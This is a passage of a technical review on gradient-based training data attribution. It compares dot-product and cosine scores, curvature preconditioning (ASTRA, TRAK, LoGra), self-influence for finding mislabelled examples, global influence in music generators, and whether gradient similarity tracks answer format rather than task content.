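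Hammoudeh and Lowd reply that gradient size matters but the standard scores exaggerate it. One likely reason is that a gradient describes only one moment in training. A badly predicted example has a large gradient until the model fits it, and the gradient then shrinks, sometimes within a few steps. If a method credits each example with the change in loss at the steps that used it, two identical examples can get scores that differ by several orders of magnitude, purely because they were used at different times. Scores computed only at the end of training understate examples the model has already fit (the low-loss penalty), so they miss examples that mattered earlier.

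These are errors in estimating how far an example moved the model over a whole training run. The remedy is a better estimate, but cosine similarity instead assumes that every example moved the model equally far. Cosine similarity can still rank examples better if the size estimates are bad enough.

Modern training also limits the effect of size in two ways. The first is gradient clipping, which caps the length of a batch's combined gradient. Suppose a batch has 64 examples, of which 63 have gradients of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 100, all at right angles. Their sum has a length of about 100.3 and points almost exactly in the outlier's direction (the cosine is 0.997). Clipping shortens the step but doesn't change its direction, so the outlier still dominates it. Clipping gives long gradients equal weight only if each batch contains a single example.

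The Adam optimizer divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradient. If every gradient in a run were ten times longer, the steps would stay the same. With Adam's usual settings, even an enormous one-off gradient can move a parameter by only about three times the learning rate in that step. But Adam rescales the batch's combined gradient, so a long gradient still contributes more to the step than the others in its batch.

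Clipping and Adam shrink differences in gradient size between batches but largely preserve them within a batch. For a model trained this way, a plain dot product overstates the effect of an example with an unusually large gradient, while cosine similarity understates it. Normalizing can also favour very short texts.

### Further training as a standard of comparison

Wei and colleagues compared both scores with a direct measurement, using the further-training test from the first section. They trained the finished model a little more with and without a chosen example, and measured the difference in the query's loss.

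Comparing a model before and after further training would be misleading, because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum and more training changes the loss anyway. Comparing two further-trained models removes most of this shared change. But a bias that varied from epoch to epoch remained on two datasets, so for their main results the researchers subtracted the average over all the runs, each of which left out one example.

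The order of the data also affects the result, so they averaged over 100 random orders, though most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20. To remove an example, they subtracted a small multiple of its loss from every batch, so that the result didn't depend on which batch the example would have been in.

The measurement takes a lot of computing. One experiment used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. It left out each of 50 examples in turn under 100 different orders, for a total of 5,000 runs. At about 12 minutes per run, this took roughly 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. Other experiments used small networks on four tabular datasets and an image network on CIFAR10.

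For each query, they then compared a method's scores for 50 or 100 randomly chosen training examples with the measured effects. They measured agreement by the cosine between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 if the scores are proportional to the effects. For a high cosine, a method therefore had to get the relative sizes of the effects right as well as their order. Rank correlations gave similar results.

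- The dot product generally agreed better than the gradient cosine, and at the start of further training it was among the best methods. On one tabular dataset the two were indistinguishable. The decay described in the first section affected both.
- DataInf, a cheap approximation to influence functions, behaved almost like the dot product. The cosine between the two sets of scores was typically above 0.95, and DataInf usually agreed slightly better with the measured effects.
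- Influence functions that solved for the curvature term step by step held their level or improved as training went on, but never reached the dot product's best agreement.
- TRAK, limited to a single model, agreed poorly.

This supports the dot product as an estimate of what a little more training would do. It seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that normalizing helped to find the passages that most raised a correct answer's probability after one training step. The difference may come from how the two groups chose their examples. Wei and colleagues scored a small random sample, which contains few extreme outliers. Chang and colleagues took the top results from millions of candidates, where a few overestimated outliers can fill the list even if the score is accurate for typical examples.

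The image results were also less favourable to the dot product. On CIFAR10, Wei and colleagues measured some large positive effects but few large negative ones. Cosine scores matched this pattern better than dot products did, although neither method agreed well with the individual effects.

On the film reviews, almost every measured effect was close to zero. The same two training phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the largest effects on nearly every query. These effects come from actual training runs, so they can't be artifacts of a gradient formula. So an example that ranks high for many queries may actually influence all of them, at least among the 50 examples in this test.

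These results do not extend to training from scratch. Wei and colleagues retrained small networks on two tabular datasets with one example left out, and the gradient scores were nearly uncorrelated with the results of retraining. The causal argument for gradient size is therefore much stronger for predicting how a finished model would respond to an example than for explaining how the example shaped the model.

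### What better curvature estimates add

If unnormalized scores perform poorly because they are badly approximated, a better approximation should improve them without removing gradient size. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this for influence functions in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*.

Before ASTRA, there were two main ways to multiply a gradient by the inverse Hessian. EKFAC treats each layer separately and makes simplifying assumptions about how its activations and errors vary. It is fast, but more computation doesn't make it more accurate. The other method repeatedly corrects a rough answer. It approaches the exact answer but can take thousands of steps. ASTRA starts from the EKFAC answer, uses EKFAC to rescale each correction, and usually settles within 200 steps.

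The researchers tested the scores by using them to predict the results of retraining. They drew 100 random halves of each training set and trained several models on each half. A method's prediction for each half is the sum of its scores for the examples in that half, so the test depends directly on additivity. For each query, they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes across the halves, then averaged it over 100 queries. For GPT-2, an early language model, the test required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

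ASTRA's influence scores reached a correlation of about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores from several trained models often raised it to 0.6. On a convolutional image network, the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC, which needs extra assumptions for this type of network. ASTRA also beat TracIn's plain dot products in most settings.

These correlations are much higher than the near-zero ones for leaving out a single example. This is probably because swapping half the data changes a model far more than random variation in training does, and because adding up thousands of scores partly cancels their individual errors.

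ASTRA's advantage depends on directions in which the training loss curves very little. Stopping the step-by-step method early has the same effect as adding a constant (damping) to the curvature in every direction. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this constant is about 0.1. The gradient's component in a direction with a curvature of 0.001 should be multiplied by 1,000, but stopping early multiplies it by only about 10. Predictions got clearly worse when Wang and colleagues kept only the high-curvature directions.

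Wei and colleagues found the opposite for further training, where more damping improved agreement. Strong damping turns an influence function into a dot product, because the constant it adds is much larger than the differences in curvature. The two results are compatible if brief further training barely moves the model along flat directions, while a full run has time to move it far. Plain dot products would then suit predicting small updates, and curvature would matter more for predicting the results of retraining.

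ASTRA's scores keep the size of each training gradient and still predict the results of retraining moderately well. But Wang and colleagues didn't include cosine similarity in their comparison, so normalizing the gradients might improve the predictions further.

### Outliers as the thing to find

Sometimes researchers are looking for the outliers. The dot product of an example's gradient with itself is the squared gradient norm, which attribution researchers call self-influence. It estimates how much a training step on an example would lower the loss on that same example. Cosine similarity can't be used this way, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1.

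Self-influence helps find wrong labels because a mislabeled example usually contradicts what the model has learned from similar examples. The model can fit such an example only by memorizing it. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe memorization as an example's influence on itself. They list data cleaning as a main use of influence methods, which involves finding the memorized examples, removing or relabeling them, and training again. In the test by Garima and colleagues described earlier, ranking examples by self-influence put most of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking.

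*Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any kind of unusual gradient. When an influence function measures each training example's effect on a fixed validation set, the validation gradients and the curvature stay the same, and only the example's own gradient varies. The paper also argues that most examples must help a trained model, so the harmful ones are a minority. It therefore proposes looking for them without a Hessian, by running a standard outlier detector on the gradients, then removing the examples it flags and retraining.

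The argument has a gap, because a rare group of examples won't necessarily have unusual gradients, and examples that do aren't necessarily harmful. An influence score's sign depends on the direction of an example's gradient relative to the validation gradients, not on the gradient's length. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare animal may have a long gradient and still improve the model. The poisoned zeros in the previous section had short gradients, so a threshold on length would have missed them.

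Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem in which a small network separates two interlocking crescents of points. Of the 250 training points, 20 had wrong labels. Two of their detectors flag long gradients. A third, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the gradients at random and flags those that are separated from the rest after few splits, so it can respond to direction as well as length.

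| Method | Accuracy at spotting wrong labels | Test accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 90% |
| Influence function with exact Hessian | 90% | 90% |
| TracIn | 82% | 91% |
| Self-influence, using DataInf | 90% | 87% |
| Gradient length | 98% | 87% |
| Isolation forest | 96% | 96% |

Gradient length was the best way to find wrong labels, but removing the examples it flagged made the network worse. The isolation forest made more mistakes, but its removals improved the network by six points. The length threshold may have hurt the network by also removing some correctly labelled examples near the boundary, which are hard to predict but help the network learn where the boundary lies. The differences are small for a test set of only 100 examples. Detection accuracy is also a generous measure, because a detector that flagged nothing would score 92%, higher than three of the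 methods in the table. Still, a detector can be good at finding bad labels without improving the model.

### Gradient length also depends on the network

Newer measurements show that the gap in gradient norm between clean and mislabelled examples varies with the design of the network. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, trained pairs of image networks on four datasets after changing 1% or 5% of the labels at random. The networks in each pair were identical except that one used batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and standard deviation across the batch. After training, Doan and colleagues measured the gradient norm of every training example.

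The mislabelled examples had clearly longer gradients than the clean ones when the network used batch normalization, but without it their gradients were shorter and harder to tell apart from the clean ones. A threshold on gradient length could therefore work well on one network and badly on a similar one trained on the same data.

Gradient length depends on more than the size of the prediction error. Batch normalization divides activations by their standard deviation σ and multiplies them by a learned scale γ, so backpropagation through the layer multiplies the error signal by γ/σ. Doan and colleagues found that this ratio was well above 1 in every batch normalization layer of a trained network. They also compared outliers with similar losses and found longer gradients in the networks with batch normalization.

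Batch normalization also makes per-example gradients less well defined. During training, it computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, so an example's gradient depends on the other examples in the batch. Layer normalization, which is common in language models, avoids this problem by computing these statistics within each example. But the measurements of clean and mislabelled gradients come from image classifiers, and the gap may be different in language models.

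### Surprise and harm

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that long gradients come mostly from wrong or unconfident predictions. Gradient length is therefore useful for finding label errors, but it can miss harmful text that the model predicts well.

A language model may predict clearly written dangerous instructions quite well, especially if it has trained on similar prose. Suppose it gives each actual token a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.01 in a harmless list of serial numbers. Other things being equal, the list's gradient would be about ten times as long per token, so a detector based on gradient length would flag the list and pass the instructions. This prediction comes from the softmax formula and was not tested in these studies, which measured gradient norms on mislabelled data rather than harmful text.

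The result would also depend on the target. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may assign a low probability to even a fluent compliant answer, which would make the gradient large. But a harmless answer with the same low probability would produce an equally large gradient, so a detector needs the gradient's direction to distinguish the two.

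## Why the same training examples rank high for every query

Attribution methods often return much the same training examples for very different queries, a pattern known as global influence. Gradient length, the usual explanation, seems to be only part of the cause. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few outliers with very long gradients outranked better matches. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length, but *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu et al., 2026) found that it left global influence almost unchanged in music generators. The results suggest that the gradients of different queries also share a direction, so training examples whose gradients point along it score well for all of them.

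### Splitting a score into three parts

Han and colleagues asked whether attribution scores could help decide how to pay musicians whose recordings trained a model. If the same recordings ranked high for everything the model generated, their owners would get part of every payment.

The experiments used two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, which generate audio token by token. The four models had 0.4 to 3.3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. They then generated 480 outputs per model, using eight prompts in each of 12 genres and five random seeds per prompt, and scored every training segment against every output.

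Raw scores have different scales for different outputs. For each output, Han and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean score of the 30,000 segments and divided by the standard deviation. This keeps the ranking for each output and stops outputs with long gradients from dominating the averages. They then split each standardized score into three parts:

- The global part is the segment's average score over all 480 outputs.
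- The group part is the average of what remains over a cluster of outputs. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the outputs into 12 clusters with similar patterns of scores.
- The specific part is whatever is left for the single output.

Suppose a segment's score averages 1.5 over all outputs and 1.9 over one cluster, and is 2.6 for one output in that cluster. The 2.6 is then the sum of 1.5 for the overall average, 0.4 for the cluster and 0.7 for the individual output.

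Each part's share is the sum of its squares over all segments and outputs, divided by the sum of the squared scores. The three shares add up to 1. Even random scores would have a global share of 1/480, or about 0.002, because an average of 480 random numbers is rarely exactly zero.

The methods included the dot product, the cosine, TracIn and two that use preconditioning, LoGra and TRAK. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra. TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), has a setting λ, and smaller values of λ make the preconditioning stronger. The table shows the global shares.

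| Method | MusicGen-S | MusicGen-L | InspireMusic-Base | InspireMusic-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.360 | 0.403 |
| Cosine | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.359 | 0.401 |
| TracIn | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 0.651 |
| LoGra | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.132 | 0.134 |
| TRAK, λ = 1 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| TRAK, λ = 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.022 |

With TracIn, nearly two thirds of the variation in InspireMusic-1.5B's scores did not depend on which output was the query. Dividing by the gradient norms changed the global share by at most 0.003. If long gradients had produced this share, normalizing should have reduced it much more.

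The group part of the dot product added between 0.11 and 0.21. Its clusters had little to do with musical style. In MusicGen-S, two outputs from the same dot-product cluster shared a genre about 10% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

### Why normalizing cannot remove the global part

Scale each query's gradient to unit length and average the results over all T queries. This average is the common direction, d:

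d = (1/T) Σₜ qₜ/|qₜ|

The average cosine between a training example's gradient g and the queries is then

(1/T) Σₜ cos(g, qₜ) = (g/|g|) · d = |d| cos(g, d)

Even though the length of g has cancelled out, an example that points along d still scores above average. The average cosine is zero for every possible example only if d is zero.

Han and colleagues found that |d| was between 0.19 and 0.29 in the four models. It would have been 0.046 if the 480 output gradients had been mutually perpendicular. The measured lengths imply that the average cosine between the gradients of two different outputs is only about 0.03 to 0.08.

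Even a modest overlap like this can decide a ranking. Suppose every query's gradient has a component of 0.3 along the common direction and 0.95 along a direction of its own. A training example that points exactly along the common direction has a cosine of 0.3 with every query. A second example has a cosine of 0.2 with one query's own direction and is perpendicular to the common direction and to the other queries' own directions, so its cosine with that query is only 0.19. The first example therefore ranks higher for every query, including the one to which the second is relevant.

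The global share also depends on how the training gradients vary. If they varied equally in all directions, the share would be about |d|², which is 0.04 for MusicGen-S and 0.08 for the two InspireMusic models. The measured shares are 2.5 to 5 times as large, so the training gradients must vary more along the common direction than along a typical query's gradient. Preconditioning can correct this imbalance.

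Search systems that don't use gradients have the same problem. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes "hubs", the few items that are nearest neighbours of many queries. Items near the centre of a dataset tend to look close to everything else.

### How strong the evidence against gradient length is

Han and colleagues also compared each segment's global score with its gradient norm. The rank correlation was between −0.06 and 0.15 for the dot product. The highest for any method was 0.32, with TracIn in InspireMusic-Base.

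A weak correlation between rank and gradient length doesn't rule out an effect of length. Lengthening a gradient makes a positive dot product larger and a negative one more negative, so long gradients can fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking and leave little overall correlation. The nearly identical shares for the dot product and the cosine are better evidence, because they show that the global part remains when length is removed.

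The global scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 with cos(g, d) for both the dot product and the cosine. Han and colleagues warn that this largely follows from the definitions. For the cosine, it follows from the equation above, apart from small differences due to standardizing. The dot product's average contains an extra factor of |g|. Norms spread over several orders of magnitude would have changed the order of the segments and lowered the correlation, so the near-perfect value suggests that most segments had gradients of similar length.

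For the preconditioned methods, the definitions don't guarantee a high correlation, but it was still 0.44 to 0.71 for LoGra and 0.52 to 0.62 for TRAK with λ = 1. Their correlations with gradient norm were between −0.09 and 0.17. This is the clearest evidence that global influence in these models comes mainly from direction.

### Whether the global part is an error

Some examples might actually affect everything a model produces. Han and colleagues tested this by removing the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores, a tenth of the data, and fine-tuning the original pretrained model again. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it with 3,000 random segments removed instead. They then measured the probability each new model assigned to the 480 outputs.

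Removing the segments that the dot product ranked highest lowered the average log-likelihood per token more than removing random segments did. The difference was 0.0018 in MusicGen-S and 0.0149 in InspireMusic-Base, which means each token became about 0.2% and 1.5% less probable, respectively, than after random removal. The drop was larger than with random removal in all four models, for both the dot product and TRAK. The global part therefore contains real information about the model, although removing so many segments at once can't show that any single one matters.

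In every model, removing the examples selected with TRAK had a larger effect than removing those selected with the dot product. In MusicGen-S, it lowered the log-likelihood by 0.0034, almost twice as much, even though TRAK's global share was less than a third of the dot product's. The global share describes the makeup of a method's scores and doesn't measure how much the examples influence the model, so a method with a small share can be better at finding the examples that affect every output.

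The specific part also passed a retraining test. Retraining MusicGen-S without the segments that had the highest specific dot-product scores for a prompt lowered the log-likelihood of that prompt's outputs by 0.0059 more than it lowered the log-likelihood of other outputs in the same cluster.

Someone explaining a single output would therefore want to remove the global part, while someone asking which data shaped the model as a whole would want to keep it. Han and colleagues suggest that the global part is more like a general payment for training on copyrighted works than a royalty on one output.

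### Reconciling this with the older results

One hypothesis is that gradient norms varied widely in the older experiments and only slightly in the music experiments. Han and colleagues don't report the spread of the norms, but their setup gives reasons to expect a narrow one. Every segment lasts ten seconds, so all segments have the same number of tokens within a given model. The segments have no class labels, so none can be mislabeled. Audio tokens are also probably hard to predict, so few segments would have the near-zero losses that make gradients very small.

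The older experiments had the sources of variation described earlier. Classifiers are almost certain about some examples and badly wrong about others, and the web passages that Chang and colleagues searched varied in length, up to 2,048 tokens.

In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the gradient's norm also depends on the step at which the gradient is computed. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that changing this step significantly altered the attribution results. The norm could therefore matter much more in an image generator than in the music models, which generate one token at a time.

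Hanawa and colleagues also looked at the top results for each query, while the music study looked at average scores over all queries. An outlier with a very long gradient can come first for half of the queries and last for the other half. It would appear repeatedly among the top results, but its average score could be close to zero, so it would add almost nothing to the global part. The music results show that length didn't cause the high averages, but not how often the same segment came first.

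To test the hypothesis, one could repeat the music experiment with segments of very different lengths, sum the gradients over tokens, and count how often each segment reaches the top ten. If the hypothesis is right, the same segments should recur in the top ten much more often with the dot product than with the cosine.

### Subtracting the average score

The simplest way to remove the global part is to subtract each example's average score over a set of queries. For cosine similarity, this is the same as subtracting d from the query's unit-length gradient:

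cos(g, q) − |d| cos(g, d) = (g/|g|) · (q/|q| − d)

Afterwards, every training example's scores average exactly zero over those queries. A different set of queries would give a different common direction, so the choice affects the result. The specific part also depended on how Han and colleagues grouped the outputs. Grouping by genre instead of by score cluster changed about half of the 50 top-ranked segments for the dot product and the cosine, and between a fifth and just over a third for the preconditioned methods.

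Search researchers call this kind of correction centering. Scaling instead uses a bank of queries to estimate how strongly each item acts as a hub, then adjusts that item's scores to compensate. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* reports that scaling works better when the queries and the items are of different kinds, such as text and images. Whether this holds for gradients is an open question.

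### How preconditioning reduces the shared part

TRAK treats a network as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Statisticians already had a formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression, and Park and colleagues adapted it. For a single model, the score is

φqᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Here φq and φᵢ are the randomly projected gradients of the query and training example i. Φ stacks the projected gradients of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to example i's correct answer. TRAK takes gradients of log(p/(1 − p)) instead of the loss, and the factor 1 − pᵢ restores the size of the prediction error.

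The matrix ΦᵀΦ is large in directions where the training gradients are large, so its inverse shrinks those directions. LoGra does something similar within each layer. Choe and colleagues show what this does to each direction. Let hⱼ be the curvature along direction j, which is roughly the average squared size of the gradients there. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the components of the two gradients in that direction, each divided by √hⱼ so that their typical size is 1. The two scores are then

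dot product = Σⱼ hⱼ aⱼ bⱼ

preconditioned score = Σⱼ [hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ)] aⱼ bⱼ

In this formula, λ is the damping. If one direction has a curvature of 100 and another has a curvature of 1, the first counts 100 times as much as the second in the dot product. With a damping of 10, it counts ten times as much, and with a damping of 0.1, the two count almost equally. This explains why a smaller λ reduced TRAK's global share in every model.

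The share was still well above chance. Preconditioning evens out the variation in the training gradients, but the queries still have something in common. Averaging TRAK's scores over three fine-tuned models didn't lower the share either, so the remaining excess is unlikely to be specific to one training run.

The same problem explains why template-like passages still ranked high after Chang and colleagues normalized the gradients. Preconditioning based on the training data didn't remove them either. A direction that all the queries share may be rare in the training data, and a matrix built from training gradients hardly shrinks rare directions. For this reason, TrackStar's matrix also includes the queries' gradients, with a weight of 90% for Wikipedia sentences and 99% for the full training set. Including them raised the mean reciprocal rank on the Wikipedia sentences from 0.295 to 0.365.

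Preconditioning also doesn't replace normalization, so a method for language models may well need both. When Choe and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 8 billion parameters, outliers with long gradients often ranked first, and they had to divide each example's score by its self-influence to correct this.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that TRAK can also fail to reliably identify influential examples when it compresses gradients by projecting them to too few dimensions. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't directly apply to large language models.

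### What this means for a detector

Detectors often compare new text with the average gradient of known unsafe examples. Averaging strengthens the directions those gradients share, which may include one common to all text as well as one related to harm.

Suppose each of 100 unsafe examples has a unit-length gradient with a component of 0.3 along a direction common to all text, 0.2 along a direction specific to unsafe text, and the rest in a direction of its own. The detector uses the average of these gradients as its reference. In the average, the individual directions mostly cancel and the other two remain. A harmless prompt whose gradient has a component of 0.5 along the common direction and 0 along the unsafe one has a cosine of 0.40 with the reference. An unsafe prompt with 0.2 along the common direction and 0.3 along the unsafe one scores 0.32. If the detector first removes the common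 direction from the reference, the scores become 0 for the harmless prompt and 0.27 for the unsafe one.

The common direction distorts the ranking only if prompts differ in how strongly they point along it, because an equal component would add the same amount to every score. The music segments differed a great deal along their common direction, and a safety team would need to check whether its own data does too.

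In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) rank training examples by their average gradient similarity to unsafe outputs. They leave out the curvature correction used in the method they build on, arguing that they need only a ranking, not an accurate estimate of influence. But the correction can change the ranking too.

Reddy and colleagues also describe an earlier score by He and colleagues that subtracts an example's similarity to safe references from its similarity to harmful ones. With g for the example's gradient and h and s for the average harmful and safe gradients, the score is

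g · h − g · s = g · (h − s)

Subtraction cancels anything that h and s contain in equal amounts, including a direction common to all text. He et al. paired each harmful instruction with a harmful answer in one set and a refusal in the other, which should also cancel much of the instruction's contribution. But harmful answers and refusals also differ in length and layout, and subtraction doesn't remove those differences.

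## Whether gradient similarity tracks content or answer format

A detector that compares the gradients of harmful answers and refusals could be picking up their layout instead of their meaning. Attribution has the same problem, because two examples with similar gradients may draw on the same skill or may only call for the same kind of answer, such as a single letter. Xia and colleagues write that LESS, their method for selecting training data by gradient cosine, "goes beyond surface form cues" to find examples of the right kind of reasoning. But *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) varied task and answer format separately and found that gradients followed the format. Findings from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, are more mixed.

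### Examples that fit both readings

To support their reading, Xia and colleagues compared different methods' selections by hand. One query was a question in Bengali about a passage, with the answer 1905. BM25 selected a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise, and a method that compares activations selected a Bengali hate speech classification example. LESS selected an English question about a passage, with the answer 1998. This example matched the query's task despite the different language, but it also matched the answer format, since both answers are years taken from a passage.

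LESS's overall selections are just as ambiguous. For TyDiQA, the benchmark that the Bengali question came from, LESS strongly favoured a dataset with many questions about passages. For the reasoning benchmark BBH, it mostly chose data with written-out reasoning. For MMLU, it mostly chose from the Flan V2 collection. Xia and colleagues consider this natural because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions.

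Kim and colleagues argue that observation alone can't show whether gradient similarity tracks task or format, because the two usually go together. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, tend to be multiple choice. They cite an earlier experiment in which Yihan Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels of a dataset, keeping the format but breaking the link between question and answer. Early in fine-tuning, the gradients tracked the format. But this experiment used only one dataset, whereas data selection compares examples from different datasets.

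### Five tasks in seven formats

Kim and colleagues took questions from five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of computer code. They rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats, which they grouped into three classes:

- Binary judgement, with the answers True/False or Yes/No.
- A choice of four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4.
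- JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, with the answer written out inside it.

A question about the capital of France could then have the answer "True", "B" or {"answer": "Paris"}. Combining each benchmark with each format gave 35 datasets, so the researchers could compare pairs that shared only a task or only a format.

They used 64 examples from each dataset and computed the loss on the answer alone. They left out the gradients of the embedding tables, which convert tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output. Two examples with the answer "B" would change some of the same entries in these tables, so their gradients could be similar just because they share a token. Leaving out the tables doesn't remove every effect of vocabulary, because the rest of the network still receives its error signal through the output table. But gradients also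 aligned between formats that share no labels, such as A–D and 1–4, which suggests that shared labels don't fully explain the similarity.

For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine over all 4,096 pairs of examples. These averages aren't directly comparable, because some datasets have noisier gradients than others. Kim and colleagues therefore treat each gradient, scaled to unit length, as a direction shared by its whole dataset plus independent noise. Let c(A, B) be the average cosine between examples from datasets A and B, and let c(A, A) be the average between different examples within A. Noise shrinks c(A, B) by a known factor, so they divide by it:

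corrected cosine = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) · c(B, B))

Suppose the average cosine is 0.25 within dataset A, 0.16 within dataset B and 0.08 between them. The divisor is √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.2, so the corrected cosine is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4. Two datasets can therefore have a high corrected cosine even when their individual examples are only slightly similar.

Datasets with the same answer format but different tasks had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. When the same benchmark was put into formats from different classes, the corrected cosine between the versions was about 0.0. This was no higher than for the 280 pairs that shared neither task nor format class, which averaged −0.001 and never exceeded 0.03. On average, the gradients for mathematics questions answered with a letter resembled those for trivia questions answered with a letter, but not those for mathematics questions answered with "True".

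The averages cover eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and format mattered more than task in all of them. Format also mattered more at ten checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model, from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, and at ten checkpoints of Pythia, another open model. The result held through the later stages of training that turned OLMo into an assistant. Format dominance is therefore not limited to models that haven't yet learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

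One possible reason is that gradient similarity is the product of error similarity and activation similarity. Two versions of a question may produce similar activations, but the answers "B" and "True" require different changes to the output. If the two error signals are at right angles, the gradients are too, however similar the activations are. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the two factors separately, so this explanation is untested.

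### How far the result reaches

In six of the seven formats, the answer contains nothing about the subject. For example, "B" could answer a question about France or fractions. JSON is the only format that spells out the answer, so the experiment can't show whether "Paris" in JSON has a similar gradient to "Paris" in an ordinary sentence. The results could differ for longer answers, whose tokens carry much more of the content.

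The measure also compares whole datasets. When Kim and colleagues compared two versions of a benchmark, at most 64 of the 4,096 pairs could match a question with itself, so similarity between individual questions would hardly affect the average. The result therefore concerns shared tasks, such as mathematics, and does not show whether gradients can identify a particular fact. Hinterleitner and colleagues' paraphrase test suggests that gradients carry some information about individual examples, although its success depended on how the response was worded.

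Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from five English question-answering benchmarks and that they chose the format classes themselves. They add that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. They dispute the claim that LESS finds shared skills, but they don't dispute its measured gains.

### The formats LESS selected

They also examined the data LESS selected in the original experiments, using the files Xia and colleagues had released. For each benchmark, LESS picked 13,533 examples from a pool of 270,679 that contained nothing from the benchmark itself. Kim and colleagues sorted the examples by answer format with rules that agreed with their own judgement on 27 of 30 test cases. They then divided each format's share of the selection by its share of the pool.

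For MMLU, LESS selected letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool and long written answers at 0.2 times theirs. For TyDiQA, it selected short answers at 1.9 times their share, and for BBH, it selected written-out reasoning at 2.4 times its share. The BBH figure depends on how the examples are labelled, and it fell to 1.7 when Kim and colleagues counted every example from the pool's reasoning dataset as written-out reasoning.

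These ratios show a preference for the benchmark's format, but format didn't determine the selection. Letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, so even at 3.7 times that share, they were only about 3% of the data selected for MMLU. LESS selected 5% of the whole pool and therefore about 18% of its letter answers, leaving out the rest even though they were in MMLU's format.

Another result from Xia and colleagues suggests that format can't explain all of the gains. When they skipped LESS's brief initial training and computed gradients from the original Llama 2, training on the selected data gave an average benchmark score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data. LESS scored 47.8 with one checkpoint from the brief training and 49.3 with all four. Kim and colleagues found that gradients already follow format in models without such training. If this also holds for Llama 2, matching the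 format was not enough to improve the scores. However, the version without the initial training also lacked the correction for the Adam optimizer, which could explain part of the difference.

### Recovering grammar and facts from pretraining data

Pretraining text has no answer format in this sense, so the question there is whether high-scoring sentences contain the relevant property or only resemble the query in other ways. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with the paired models described in the first section. The models had 125 or 356 million parameters and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical:

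- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Question word order: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

They scored each training sentence z by how much more similar it was to the correct sentence s⁺ than to the incorrect one s⁻:

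contrast(z) = score(z, s⁺) − score(z, s⁻)

The two sentences share their topic and almost all their wording, so the subtraction largely cancels the effects of topic and wording. This made a large difference for reflexives and negative polarity items, where the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant data.

The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. All three methods scale gradients to unit length, so they differ only in how they handle curvature. Plain gradient cosine does not account for curvature, and K-FAC is a slightly simpler version of the EKFAC approximation described earlier.

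| Property | Plain gradient cosine | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Question word order | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four. Sindlinger and colleagues describe plain gradient cosine as consistently the weakest, although TrackStar did much worse on question word order. The figures for question word order are less certain than the others, because in a hand-checked sample of the sentences the researchers' filter picked out, only 62% had the construction. The researchers also trained each model only once.

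BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, because "himself" and "herself" are the only words that differ between the two sentences. It matched the best gradient method on question word order and did worse on the other two properties. The gradient methods found the reflexives less easily, so they are clearly not just matching keywords, but the relevant sentences they retrieved often shared the key word with the query. Of the relevant sentences K-FAC retrieved for reflexives, 96% contained the same pronoun as the query. For negative polarity items, 79% contained the same item and 17% contained a different one.

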